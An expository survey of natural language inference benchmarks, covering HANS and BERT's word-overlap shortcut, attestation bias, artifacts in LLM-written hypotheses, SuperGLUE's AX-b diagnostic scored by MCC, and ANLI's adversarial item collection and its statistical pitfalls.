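A hypothesis-only test cannot detect clues in the overlap between premise and hypothesis, because finding them requires both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built HANS to test whether models use this overlap, and described it in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They proposed three rules of thumb that a model might learn and wrote items on which each rule gives the wrong answer.

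| Heuristic | Rule | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails anything made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

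The rules are nested. Every constituent is a subsequence, and every subsequence overlaps completely with the premise.

For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 items from each template, or 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis for being absurd. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because it was often unclear whether a non-entailed hypothesis was neutral or contradictory.

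BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, had scored 84% on that test. Its accuracy on HANS depended almost entirely on the correct answer.

| BERT's accuracy on HANS (%) | Entailed items | Non-entailed items |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95 | 16 |
| Subsequence | 99 | 4 |
| Constituent | 98 | 16 |

BERT's average over all six groups is 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but it was answering "entailment" to nearly everything rather than guessing. It got none of the non-entailed items right when the hypothesis only swapped subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". It did best on clauses introduced by words such as "if" and "unless", correctly rejecting about half. Three older models did even worse on most of the non-entailed items.

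### How people did on HANS

HANS sentences can be confusing, so McCoy and colleagues also tested people. They divided the items into 114 categories, drew 20 from each and collected five judgements per item on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant earned $2 for judging 57 items and ten very easy checks, such as whether a sentence entails itself. They excluded the 105 participants who missed any check, and the remaining 95 averaged 76% accuracy. Three linguists who had not heard of the project each labelled one item per category and averaged 97%.

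McCoy and colleagues compare the 76% with the 92% that people scored on MultiNLI and conclude that HANS is harder for people. The two figures measure different things, however. The MultiNLI score is a majority vote of five, while the HANS score is an average for individuals, who earned about $7 an hour instead of $17. If each person had an independent 76% chance of getting any item right, a vote of five would be right 91% of the time:

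$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.76^k\, 0.24^{5-k} \approx 0.91$$

In practice, some items mislead most people, so a vote would help less than this. Still, the scoring rule could account for much of the apparent difference between the two tests.

The crowd workers scored 75% on entailed items and 77% on non-entailed ones, so their mistakes do not seem to come from relying on word overlap between premise and hypothesis. By contrast, BERT's accuracy on the two kinds of item differed by about 85 points.

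### Why training leaves the shortcut in place

*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) describes a toy task that helps explain this. The premise and hypothesis are strings of the letters a, b and c, and the premise entails the hypothesis only if both begin with the same letter. If, by accident, every entailed hypothesis in the training data also ends in c and no other hypothesis does, a model can get every training item right by checking the hypothesis's last letter. Learning to compare the first letters would not improve its training accuracy.

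Real data is less extreme, but it also favors guessing from word overlap. Among MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs, McCoy and colleagues found 2,419 in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in 2,158 of these pairs and not in the other 261. The table compares a model that always answers "entailment" to such pairs with one that works out their grammar correctly.

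| | Overlap rule | Correct grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 2,419 overlap pairs | 89.2% | 100% |
| Errors on those pairs, as a share of all training pairs | 0.07% | 0% |
| Accuracy on HANS | 50% | 100% |

Replacing the overlap rule with correct grammar would remove errors on only 0.07% of the training data, so fine-tuning does very little to teach a model the grammar. On HANS, the same change would raise accuracy by 50 points.

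A model may not learn the right lesson even from the exceptions. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can label these correctly by learning a second shortcut, that a negation only in the premise means contradiction.

Negation in the hypothesis shows the same imbalance. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) uses a MultiNLI training set of 206,175 pairs. Only 1,521 of these are entailed pairs with "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the hypothesis. Models trained on this set tend to do worst on neutral pairs with these words, as we would expect if they had learned to associate negation with contradiction.

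If the training data is to blame, different data should help. McCoy and colleagues enlarged MultiNLI's training set by about 8% with 30,000 new items made from the HANS templates. BERT then scored 100% on all six groups of HANS items and did no worse on MultiNLI. The model had been capable of the task all along, although it may have learned the templates rather than a general rule.

To check, they left some templates out of the training data and tested BERT on those. It got every non-entailed subject-object swap right, but it got every passive sentence wrong, entailed or not. On a separate set of non-entailed comparisons between people or animals, the extra training raised its accuracy from 28% to 73% on short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones. BERT had learned something more general than the templates, but it still relied on shortcuts in other cases.

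### HANS since BERT

BERT still uses the shortcut. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, reports that BERT trained on MultiNLI scores 52.4% on HANS and 9.5% on non-entailed lexical overlap items. Training that discounted the shortcuts the method had found raised the second figure to 54.3% and lowered MultiNLI accuracy by about one point. The result varied widely between runs.

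Larger models that answer from a prompt do much better. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, asked GPT-4o whether each hypothesis logically followed from its premise. It scored 82% on HANS, whether it was given no solved examples or five. The BERT model they fine-tuned scored 52% and answered "entailment" to 94.7% of the items. GPT-4o was more accurate than the average crowd worker, but 15 points behind the linguists.

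Min and colleagues do not give separate scores for entailed and non-entailed items, but another experiment of theirs suggests that some of the old bias toward "yes" remained. When they added a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o answered "no" more often and its accuracy rose to 87%, so at least some of its earlier mistakes must have been "yes" answers to non-entailed items.

On HANS, base models also did better when they were larger and when they were given a few solved examples, which helped on most of the tests that Madaan and colleagues ran. The researchers found almost no HANS items in the pretraining text of their own two models, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain those models' results. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, never rose above chance on HANS during training on 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

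Small models fine-tuned on MultiNLI still use the overlap shortcut. GPT-4o, from 2024, mostly did not, though it may still have used it sometimes. GPT-4o also had to answer "yes" or "no" without working through the grammar first. Models that reason before answering would probably score closer to the linguists' 97%, but no HANS scores appear to have been published for the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026.

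### Answering from remembered facts

Large language models can also ignore the premise and answer from facts they learned in training, an error that doesn't depend on annotators' habits. If the premise is that the Eiffel Tower moved to Rome in 2010 and the hypothesis is that it is in Paris, a model might answer "entailment" because it learned that the tower is in Paris. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) calls this attestation bias.

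The researchers first asked each model whether each hypothesis was true on its own. Then they took pairs in which the premise entailed the hypothesis and replaced each premise with a random one, so that the hypothesis no longer followed. The models still answered "entailment" to some of these pairs, which a model that used the premise would never do. They gave this answer more often when they had labeled the hypothesis true.

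*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the bias is harmful only when the model does not already treat the premise as true. Anything that follows from a true premise is also true, so the truth of the hypothesis is then a reasonable guide to the label. But this can hold only on average. For example, a true premise about the height of the Eiffel Tower does not entail the true hypothesis that Paris is the capital of France.

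Some of the difficulty lies in the definition of the task, which has always allowed readers to use ordinary knowledge of the world. Poliak and colleagues cite an older proposal by Oren Glickman, Ido Dagan and others that draws a clearer line. Under this proposal, a premise $P$ entails a hypothesis $H$ only if it makes the hypothesis more probable:

$$\Pr(H \mid P) > \Pr(H)$$

By that standard, a premise does not entail an unrelated fact, even a well-known one, so a model that answers "entailment" is wrong.

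Attestation bias resembles the SNLI shortcut in that the hypothesis alone determines the answer, but it comes from pretraining. Better-written training items would therefore not remove it, and a test whose premises are all true might never reveal it. The evidence comes from models of 2023 and 2024, so it does not show how strong the bias is in current models.

### Inference items written by language models

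Researchers increasingly use language models instead of crowd workers to write datasets. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, tested whether this avoids the old artifacts. They had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B write hypotheses for about a third of SNLI's training captions, using almost the same instructions the crowd workers received. They then fine-tuned BERT to predict the labels from the hypotheses alone.

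BERT scored 72% on the human-written hypotheses and between 86% and 96% on those from the three models. The models' hypotheses were far more repetitive than the crowd workers'. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the training set that GPT-4 generated, and Proebsting and Poliak's word counts imply that about a third of GPT-4's contradictions contain "swimming". A simple classifier using only ten words scored above 60% on each model's hypotheses, but barely better than guessing on the human ones.

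Some of the patterns in the models' hypotheses also appear in people's. GPT-4's true hypotheses often mention a "person" or "activity", its neutral ones add a purpose or say that people are friends, and its contradictions describe people sleeping. As a result, a BERT model trained only on human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than on the human ones. The models' hypotheses shared few words with the originals, which suggests that the models had not simply copied SNLI. They did seem to borrow from the examples in their instructions, as the crowd workers probably had.

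Accurate labels did not prevent surface cues. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. Checking items one at a time would therefore have favoured GPT-4's data and missed the cues, which appear only across thousands of items.

They studied unfiltered output from models that are now several generations old, and many dataset builders filter model output. Without filtering, a test built from model output would give fine-tuned models a large advantage over people. A fine-tuned model could reach 96% on one of these sets without the premises, while a person new to the test would have to read both the premise and the hypothesis.

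## SuperGLUE's diagnostic set: the inference score that stayed below the human one

GLUE came with a small extra diagnostic set that its builders wrote by hand, partly to keep out the surface cues found in crowd-written data. GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, kept it under the name AX-b. By 2023 the best systems had passed the human scores on SuperGLUE's other inference tests but still scored slightly below people on AX-b.

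### How the items were written

To build the set in *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) started with a list of linguistic phenomena and looked for sentences in news, Reddit posts, Wikipedia and academic papers that could illustrate each one. They edited each sentence in two slightly different ways, then labelled the pair twice, using each version once as the premise.

In one pair, the first sentence has a Starbucks spokesperson saying that the timing of a meeting "has not been set", and the second says it "has not been considered". If nobody has considered the timing, nobody has set it, so the second sentence entails the first. The reverse does not hold, because people may have discussed the timing without settling it. A model that only measures how similar two sentences are will give the same answer in both directions and get one wrong.

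The set has 1,104 items, of which 42% are entailment, 35% neutral and 23% contradiction. Each item has one or more of 33 tags, covering word meaning, sentence structure, logic, and knowledge of the world. To check for annotation artifacts, the builders tested hypothesis-only models trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. These scored 32.7% and 36.4% on the diagnostic items, about what random guessing would give, so the cues in those datasets don't help here.

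Wang and colleagues meant the set for studying errors, not ranking systems. The overall score depends on how many examples they happened to write for each phenomenon, and they advise against comparing a model's scores across categories.

SuperGLUE's leaderboard still shows an overall score. SuperGLUE does not include MultiNLI, so Wang and colleagues merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single "not entailment" label and asked entrants to use the model they had submitted for RTE, which has the same two labels. This leaves 460 entailed items and 644 that are not entailed.

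### The Matthews correlation coefficient

A model that always answers "not entailment" gets 58.3% of AX-b right without reading anything. SuperGLUE therefore scores the set with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which gives no credit for favouring the more common label:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of entailed items the model labels correctly, and $FN$ is the number it labels as non-entailed. $TN$ is the number of non-entailed items it labels correctly, and $FP$ is the number it labels as entailed.

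The coefficient is 1 if every answer is right and −1 if every answer is wrong. It is 0 when the model predicts "entailment" at the same rate for entailed and non-entailed items, because its answers then carry no information about the label. If a model always gives the same answer, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and the score is 0 by convention. The leaderboard multiplies the coefficient by 100. GLUE used a version for three labels, called $R_3$.

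### The leaderboard in 2023

Declerck and colleagues reproduced the top five systems from the SuperGLUE leaderboard in 2023. The table shows their scores on the inference tests. ST-MoE-32B and PaLM 540B are large Google models, and Turing NLR v5 is the Microsoft model that had scored higher than people on RTE in GLUE.

| System | RTE | CommitmentBank | AX-g | AX-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vega v2 | 96.0 | 98.6 | 100.0 | −0.4 |
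| ST-MoE-32B | 93.5 | 96.9 | 96.1 | 72.3 |
| Turing NLR v5 | 94.1 | 95.9 | 93.3 | 67.8 |
| ERNIE 3.0 | 92.6 | 98.6 | 92.7 | 68.6 |
| PaLM 540B | 94.1 | 94.4 | 95.5 | 72.9 |
| People | 93.6 | 95.8 | 99.3 | 76.6 |

CommitmentBank tests whether a reader can tell if a speaker is committed to the truth of a clause inside a longer sentence. In one item, the speaker asks "do you think we are, setting a trend?" and the hypothesis is that they are setting a trend. The question doesn't settle whether they are. SuperGLUE kept only items on which more than 80% of annotators agreed, so both people and models can score high.

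The AX-g result does not show that models outperform people. AX-g tests for gender bias with pairs of items that differ only in whether a pronoun is male or female, and the score in the table is the percentage of pairs on which a system gives the same answer to both items. A system that gives the same answer to every item scores 100. In 2019, BERT scored 97.8 but got only 51.7% of the items right, while people got 99.7% right. Declerck and colleagues count AX-g among the six SuperGLUE tests on which machines outperform people, but without accuracy figures for AX-g, the count should be five.

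Vega v2's −0.4 on AX-b is odd for the system with the best RTE score. *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference* (Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez, 2025) reports Vega v2's accuracy on the diagnostic set and its F1 score for each label. F1 combines how many of a label's items a model finds with how often it is right when it gives that label. These figures are enough to work out Vega v2's individual counts, which reproduce the leaderboard's −0.4. The table compares them with the counts for Phi-3 Medium, a small open model the same researchers prompted without fine-tuning.

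| Answers | "Entailment" on the 460 entailed items | "Entailment" on the 644 others | Accuracy | MCC × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not entailment" | 0 | 0 | 58.3% | 0 |
| Vega v2 | 411 | 577 | 43.3% | −0.4 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 435 | 231 | 76.8% | 59 |

Vega v2 answered "entailment" to 89% of the entailed items and 90% of the others, so its answers were almost unrelated to the correct label. The cause is unclear, but accidentally swapping the two labels would not explain it, because a capable model with swapped labels would score far below zero.

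Phi-3 Medium was also biased towards answering "entailment". It missed only 5% of the entailed items but wrongly labelled 36% of the others as entailed. BERT showed a stronger form of this bias on HANS.

### A gap of about two items in a hundred

Leaving Vega v2 aside, systems improved greatly on AX-b. In 2019, a version of BERT trained first on MultiNLI and then on RTE scored 38.0, about 39 points below the human score. PaLM scored 72.9, less than four points below the human score.

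The human score is too imprecise to support a gap of that size. It comes from crowd workers who labelled 100 items drawn at random, with the majority of five votes as the human answer. They got 88% right. To see how uncertain the coefficient is, suppose that the two labels were equally common and that people made mistakes equally often on both. The coefficient would then be $2p - 1$, where $p$ is accuracy, so a score of 0.766 would mean an accuracy of 88.3%. The 95% margin on that accuracy is

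$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.883 \times 0.117}{100}} \approx 0.063,$$

and doubling it gives a margin of about 0.13 on the coefficient. The human score could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 64 to 89, a range that includes every system in the table except Vega v2. On the same assumptions, PaLM's score corresponds to an accuracy of about 86.5%, less than two items in a hundred below people. AX-b's actual labels are split 42% to 58%, which changes these figures only slightly.

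Even with human labels for all 1,104 items, the margin of error would still be about 0.04, roughly the size of the gap.

The score of 76.6 may understate what careful people can do. For GLUE, six researchers in language processing each labelled 50 sentence pairs in both directions, and their average $R_3$ was 0.80. They chose among three labels and were scored individually. A majority vote would probably have scored higher.

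The crowd workers had some help, though. The diagnostic set has no training data, so Wang and colleagues let them practise on up to 30 RTE items and admitted only those who scored at or above the median. The instructions also included a worked example of a double negation, explaining that someone who "does not disagree" with an opinion agrees with it.

### Why a rule that works for "some dogs" fails for "no dogs"

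One of the hardest categories was downward monotonicity, in which replacing a word with a more general one no longer preserves truth.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Some dogs are barking. | Some animals are barking. | Yes |
| Some animals are barking. | Some dogs are barking. | No |
| No dogs are barking. | No animals are barking. | No |
| No animals are barking. | No dogs are barking. | Yes |

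The first inference holds because all dogs are animals, so a barking dog is also a barking animal. "No dogs are barking" doesn't imply "No animals are barking", because a seal might be barking. But if no animals are barking, then no dogs are, so with "no" the inference runs from the general word to the specific one.

Linguists call "some" upward monotone and "no" downward monotone, while "exactly one" is neither. Someone with exactly one pet squirrel may also have a cat, so they do not necessarily have exactly one pet. They do not necessarily have exactly one happy pet squirrel either. "Every" is downward monotone for the noun and upward monotone for the verb, so "Every dog barks" entails both the more specific "Every small dog barks" and the more general "Every dog makes a noise."

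Deleting words works like choosing a more general term. "Some small dogs are barking" entails "Some dogs are barking", but "No small dogs are barking" does not entail "No dogs are barking". A model that has learned to accept shorter and vaguer hypotheses will therefore do well on ordinary items, where most inferences are upward, and give the opposite of the correct answer on downward ones. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in their 2018 models that used attention, a mechanism for comparing words across the two sentences. These models detected when a word had been deleted or replaced, but treated every context as upward. Across all the models tested, scores on downward items ranged from −11 to 12 on a scale where 0 is chance.

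Accepting part of the premise as entailed also fails with disjunction (sentences joined by "or"). "Life is either a daring adventure or nothing at all" does not entail "Life is a daring adventure", although the second sentence entails the first.

For restrictivity, a model has to determine whether a modifier narrows down what the sentence is about. A student who has finished "all of my homework due today" may still have other homework, because "due today" picks out only some of it. But if someone has got rid of "all those pesky bedbugs", it follows that none of the bedbugs are left, because "pesky" only expresses annoyance. Both modifiers come after "all", so grammar alone does not determine whether the sentence must stay true without the modifier. The 2018 models scored between −36 and 9.

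Double negatives sometimes cancel out, as when "not impossible to navigate" entails "possible to navigate", but not always. "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" means that every hummingbird the speaker has seen was flying. It does not entail "I have never seen a hummingbird", although the reverse inference holds. A model that treats each negative word as a sign of contradiction is unlikely to label such pairs correctly.

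Wang and colleagues reported that by July 2019 leading systems had improved on double negation but still did poorly on restrictivity, and even worse on disjunction and downward monotonicity. The best overall $R_3$ was 0.42, about half the human figure. The 2023 leaderboard gives only overall scores, so it doesn't show which categories account for the later gains.

### Negation, quantifiers and monotonicity in newer tests

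Quantifiers seem to have become much easier for models, at least in formal arguments. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, which are two-premise arguments such as "No dogs are cats; some pets are dogs; therefore some pets are not cats". Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged validity correctly more than 95% of the time, and the average across all 14 was 81.7%.

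The same study also marked the answers by whether each conclusion was believable, and the average was only 56.2%. A valid argument can have an absurd conclusion, so a model that judges validity well should often disagree with labels for believability. The study nevertheless presents the low average as a weakness in judging plausibility.

Results on negation are less consistent. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on arguments from general rules that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". Models with more than 90% overall accuracy generally handled negation well, but GPT-4o scored at or below chance on three argument patterns involving negation when given no solved examples.

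Failure rates can be much higher in ethical decisions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% of the time under compound negation.

The most recent models still have trouble when negation conflicts with a well-known answer. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted "not" or another negative into questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" When GPT-5.6 Luna had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one, here "Madrid", in 52.0% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 39.7%.

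These are plain errors, but they are not inference scores, because the models had to produce a new answer to a rather unnatural question instead of just judging a given sentence. There is also no human score for comparison. Some people would surely read "What is not the capital of Spain?" too fast and say Madrid, though probably fewer than half would.

Yoon and colleagues also looked inside four smaller open models to find out why this happens. The word "not" weakened the parts of the model that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthened parts that favour other cities, such as Paris. When a model was very confident in its original answer, the weakening was often not enough to change it. These models repeated their original answer more often as their confidence in it rose, although knowing the right answer ought to make it easier to avoid. It is unknown whether the same mechanism explains the errors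 of GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

Negation thus has the clearest evidence of continuing difficulty among the phenomena in the diagnostic set. The best-known dedicated test of monotonicity is older. In *Can Neural Networks Understand Monotonicity Reasoning?*, Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) found that the leading inference models of the time scored below 55% on it and did especially badly on downward items. Models have changed too much since then for that score to show whether monotonicity is still hard.

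People do not seem to disagree unusually often about such items. Choi (2026), in *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, used a program to find SNLI and MultiNLI hypotheses containing words that are not upward monotone, then compared how far the five original annotators had agreed. Choi had expected more disagreement on these hypotheses but found slightly more agreement, though the difference was too small to matter. In MultiNLI, such words appeared in 35% of the hypotheses with unanimous labels and about 31% of those with a bare majority.

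Five people can agree on a label and all be wrong, so agreement is not the same as accuracy. Many of these hypotheses also need no reasoning about monotonicity, as when "nobody" contradicts a caption describing a crowd. Choi checked the program's tags by hand and found that about 10 of the 25 mismatches concerned words such as "only" and "many", whose monotonicity semanticists still dispute.

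## Adversarial NLI: a test built from models' errors

The best models of the day were bound to do badly on the test in *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI; Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), because every item was one that one of them had just gotten wrong. Models had matched GLUE's human scores within about a year, so the researchers wanted a benchmark that would last longer. ANLI was still the hardest of the five inference tests that Madaan and colleagues ran in 2024.

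### How people wrote and checked the items

A crowd worker received a premise of a few sentences and a target label. The worker had to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that a particular model would misclassify. The worker immediately saw the probability the model assigned to each label. If the model was right, the worker tried again with a new hypothesis, up to five times in the first round and ten in the later ones. If the model was wrong, the worker noted why it might have failed. Workers earned a bonus for each misclassified hypothesis whose label other people confirmed.

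Two other workers, called verifiers, then labelled each hypothesis that had fooled the model. If they disagreed, a third verifier labelled it too. An item could enter the development or test set only if two verifiers chose the writer's label. If two verifiers agreed on a different label, the researchers kept the item for training only. If no two verifiers agreed, the researchers discarded it.

One item from the first round went through all of these steps. Its premise is a passage about Kota Ramakrishna Karanth, an Indian lawyer and politician who was minister of land revenue for the Madras Presidency in 1946 and 1947. The passage ends with the fact that he was the elder brother of a noted novelist. The target label was neutral, and the worker wrote, "Kota Ramakrishna Karanth has a brother who was a novelist and a politician."

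Both occupations appear in the passage, but Karanth is the politician and his brother is the novelist. The brother may also have gone into politics, so the hypothesis is neither definitely correct nor definitely incorrect. BERT wrongly answered "entailment". One verifier chose neutral and another chose entailment. The third chose neutral, so the item entered the development set.

### Three rounds against stronger models

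After each round, the researchers trained a new model on everything collected so far and had the writers try to fool it. The second and third rounds also used training data from FEVER, a collection of factual claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model attacked | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
| Its training data | SNLI, MultiNLI | The same, plus FEVER and round 1 | The same, plus round 2 |
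| Source of premises | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech transcripts, how-to guides, RTE |
| Training items | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test items | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Hypotheses that fooled the model | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Hypotheses that fooled it and had a confirmed label | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |

In the last two rounds, the writers faced several copies of RoBERTa that differed only in their random starting points. One copy was picked at random for each turn, which kept writers from exploiting the quirks of a single copy.

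The models became harder to fool. Writers needed an average of 3.4 attempts to do so in the first round and 6.4 in the second and third. On Wikipedia passages alone, the share of hypotheses that fooled the model and had their labels confirmed fell from 18.3% to 6.9%.

The test scores of the attacked models hide this progress. BERT scored zero on the first test because the test contained only its errors. The copies of RoBERTa had slightly different weaknesses, so they scored 19.3% and 20.4%, still well below the 33% expected from guessing. In the second round, writers fooled RoBERTa with about one hypothesis in twelve, but it got four fifths of the resulting test wrong.

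### The first scores

The next table shows models trained on SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and all three rounds of ANLI. The writers had not targeted XLNet, another language model from 2019.

| Accuracy (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MultiNLI matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 86.0 |
| XLNet | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 89.6 |
| RoBERTa | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 60.2 |

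Adding the premise to the hypothesis raised RoBERTa's score by 24 points in round 1, but by only 2.6 points in round 2 and 1.6 in round 3. A score near 50% on 1,000 items has a margin of error of about three points, so the last two gains could be due to chance. Nie and colleagues concluded that the later tests were too difficult for the best models to outperform a guess from the hypothesis alone. A RoBERTa trained only on ANLI still scored about 86% on MultiNLI, so poor training data was not the reason for the small gains.

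The hypothesis-only scores also show that ANLI itself has some annotation artifacts. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored between 29% and 33% on the three tests, no better than guessing. The clues from those datasets were gone, presumably because a model that had learned them would seldom have misclassified a hypothesis containing one. But writers left other clues, which a model could learn from ANLI's training items. Inference may therefore explain little of RoBERTa's margin of 11 to 16 points above chance in the last two rounds.

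### What the items demand

A linguist working with Williams and colleagues spent several hundred hours tagging each of ANLI's 3,200 development items with the kinds of reasoning a person would need to reach its label. An item can have several tags, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Share of items (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside facts, plausibility, parts and wholes | 58.4 | 62.7 | 63.9 |
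| Numbers, including dates and ages | 40.8 | 38.5 | 20.3 |
| Negation, conjunction, comparison, word meaning | 31.4 | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| Reference: pronouns, names, family relations | 24.5 | 29.4 | 27.5 |
| Pragmatics, rearranged sentences, wordplay | 29.5 | 29.1 | 25.6 |

The tags are fairly reproducible. A second linguist tagged 200 of the items and agreed with the first on 92% of decisions about broad categories and 75% of decisions about finer ones.

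Items about numbers became half as common in round 3. RoBERTa may have learned to handle them from the earlier rounds, which would have pushed writers towards other weaknesses. As some evidence for this, adding ANLI to RoBERTa's training data raised its score on a separate test of numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, while its score on a test of negation barely changed. The new sources of text also contributed to the drop, since numbers matter in about 40% of the Wikipedia items and only 3.5% of the fiction items.

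About a fifth of the items in round 1 and a quarter of those in rounds 2 and 3 depend on facts that the reader must supply from outside the passage. In one example, a news report describes a motorcyclist who left the road and hit a lamppost, and the hypothesis is that the lamppost was stationary. Both verifiers chose entailment, since lampposts do not normally move, but RoBERTa labeled the item neutral.

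Pragmatics covers what a speaker suggests without stating it. In one item, a man answering a survey gives all the information he feels comfortable sharing, and the hypothesis is that he gave some of it. The gold label is contradiction, because "some" usually suggests "not all". In strict logic, anyone who gave all of it also gave some of it, so RoBERTa's answer of "entailment" is defensible. Two verifiers agreed with the writer's label, and under the usual definition of the task, the judgment of typical readers determines the correct answer.

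Other items depend on when they are read. *Toolbox Murders* is a 2004 horror remake of a 1978 film of the same name. The hypothesis in one item is that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old, and the gold label is entailment because the writer was working in 2019. In 2026 the films are 48 and 22 years old, so a model that knows the date and subtracts correctly will get the item wrong. It is unclear how many items have gone out of date this way, but the number can only grow unless the prompt gives the year of writing.

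Reference was the hardest category overall for the models of 2020, followed by pragmatics and outside knowledge. The RoBERTa model from round 3 gave the correct label an average probability of 0.41 on items about reference and 0.52 on items about numbers.

The linguist rejected the gold label on 3.3% of the items in round 1, 2.5% in round 2 and 2.2% in round 3, and found about another 3% ambiguous. A model that got all of these items wrong could still score about 94%, so bad labels explain very little of the low scores. The true rate of bad labels may be somewhat higher, because the linguist's task was to explain how a reader would reach the gold label, and it is easier to accept a label you already know than to reach it independently.

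### The missing human score

Nie and colleagues did not report human accuracy on the finished test. The closest figure, in an appendix, is how often verifiers agreed with the writer's label.

| | SNLI | MultiNLI | ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the writer (%) | 85.8 | 85.2 | 86.1 | 84.6 | 83.9 |

The ANLI figures must describe only the items the researchers kept, so their similarity to the SNLI figures doesn't show that people find the two datasets about equally easy. In the last two rounds, verifiers confirmed just under half of the hypotheses that had fooled the model, so agreement across all of those hypotheses would have been far lower. Every item that was kept had the support of two verifiers out of two or three, so agreement could not have fallen below 67%, whatever people thought of the items.

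SNLI and MultiNLI had no such minimum, because people labelled those items before the researchers dropped any. Individual new annotators would probably agree with ANLI's labels less than 84% to 86% of the time, although a majority vote would do better.

A related experiment suggests that people can label items with premises of this length accurately. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, had experts write 1,000 hypotheses about ten paragraphs from old books. Crowd workers individually labelled 93.2% of them correctly. That test was easier than ANLI because it had two labels instead of three, the experts were not writing against a model, and the researchers had already removed 21 items on which nine or fewer of 15 other workers chose the intended label.

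*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) cites the near-random ANLI score of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, as evidence that models were still far from human performance on the test. That was surely true at the time, because the human verifiers agreed with the labels far more often than chance would predict. But without a measured human score, we can't tell how large the gap was or what score a model would need to close it.

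### Why equal accuracy can look like a large gap

A test made of one model's errors gives that model a score of zero however good it is. The score of any other model depends on how many of those errors it shares. If A is the attacked model and B is another one, then

$$\text{B's accuracy on A's errors} = 1 - \Pr(\text{B wrong} \mid \text{A wrong}).$$

Suppose that A and B are both right on 90% of ordinary items.

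| Share of A's errors that B also makes | A's score on the test | B's score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, if their errors are unrelated | 0% | 90% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

All of the differences in the table come from how the errors overlap, since the two models are equally accurate.

If a person and a model each get 90% of ordinary items right and their mistakes are unrelated, the person would score 90% on a test made only of items the model got wrong, while the model would score zero. Verification widens the gap further because it removes items that people tend to get wrong. ANLI therefore cannot provide a fair comparison between people and the models that writers attacked. For later models, only the advantage that verification gives people is certain to remain, since nobody chose the items for being hard for those models in particular.

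### Why wrong labels collect among the errors

Selecting a model's errors also selects items with wrong labels, because a model that answers such an item correctly appears to have failed. Let $e$ be the share of labels that are wrong and $a$ the share of items that the model really gets right. Ignoring the rare items on which both the label and the model are wrong, the share of apparent errors that are really label errors is

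$$\frac{ea}{ea + (1-e)(1-a)}.$$

If 2% of the labels in the original set are wrong and the model is right 90% of the time, the share of wrong labels in the adversarial set is $0.018/(0.018 + 0.098)$, or about 16%. This share rises as models improve.

| Model's true accuracy | Share of apparent errors that are label errors |
|---|---|
| 70% | 5% |
| 90% | 16% |
| 95% | 28% |
| 99% | 67% |

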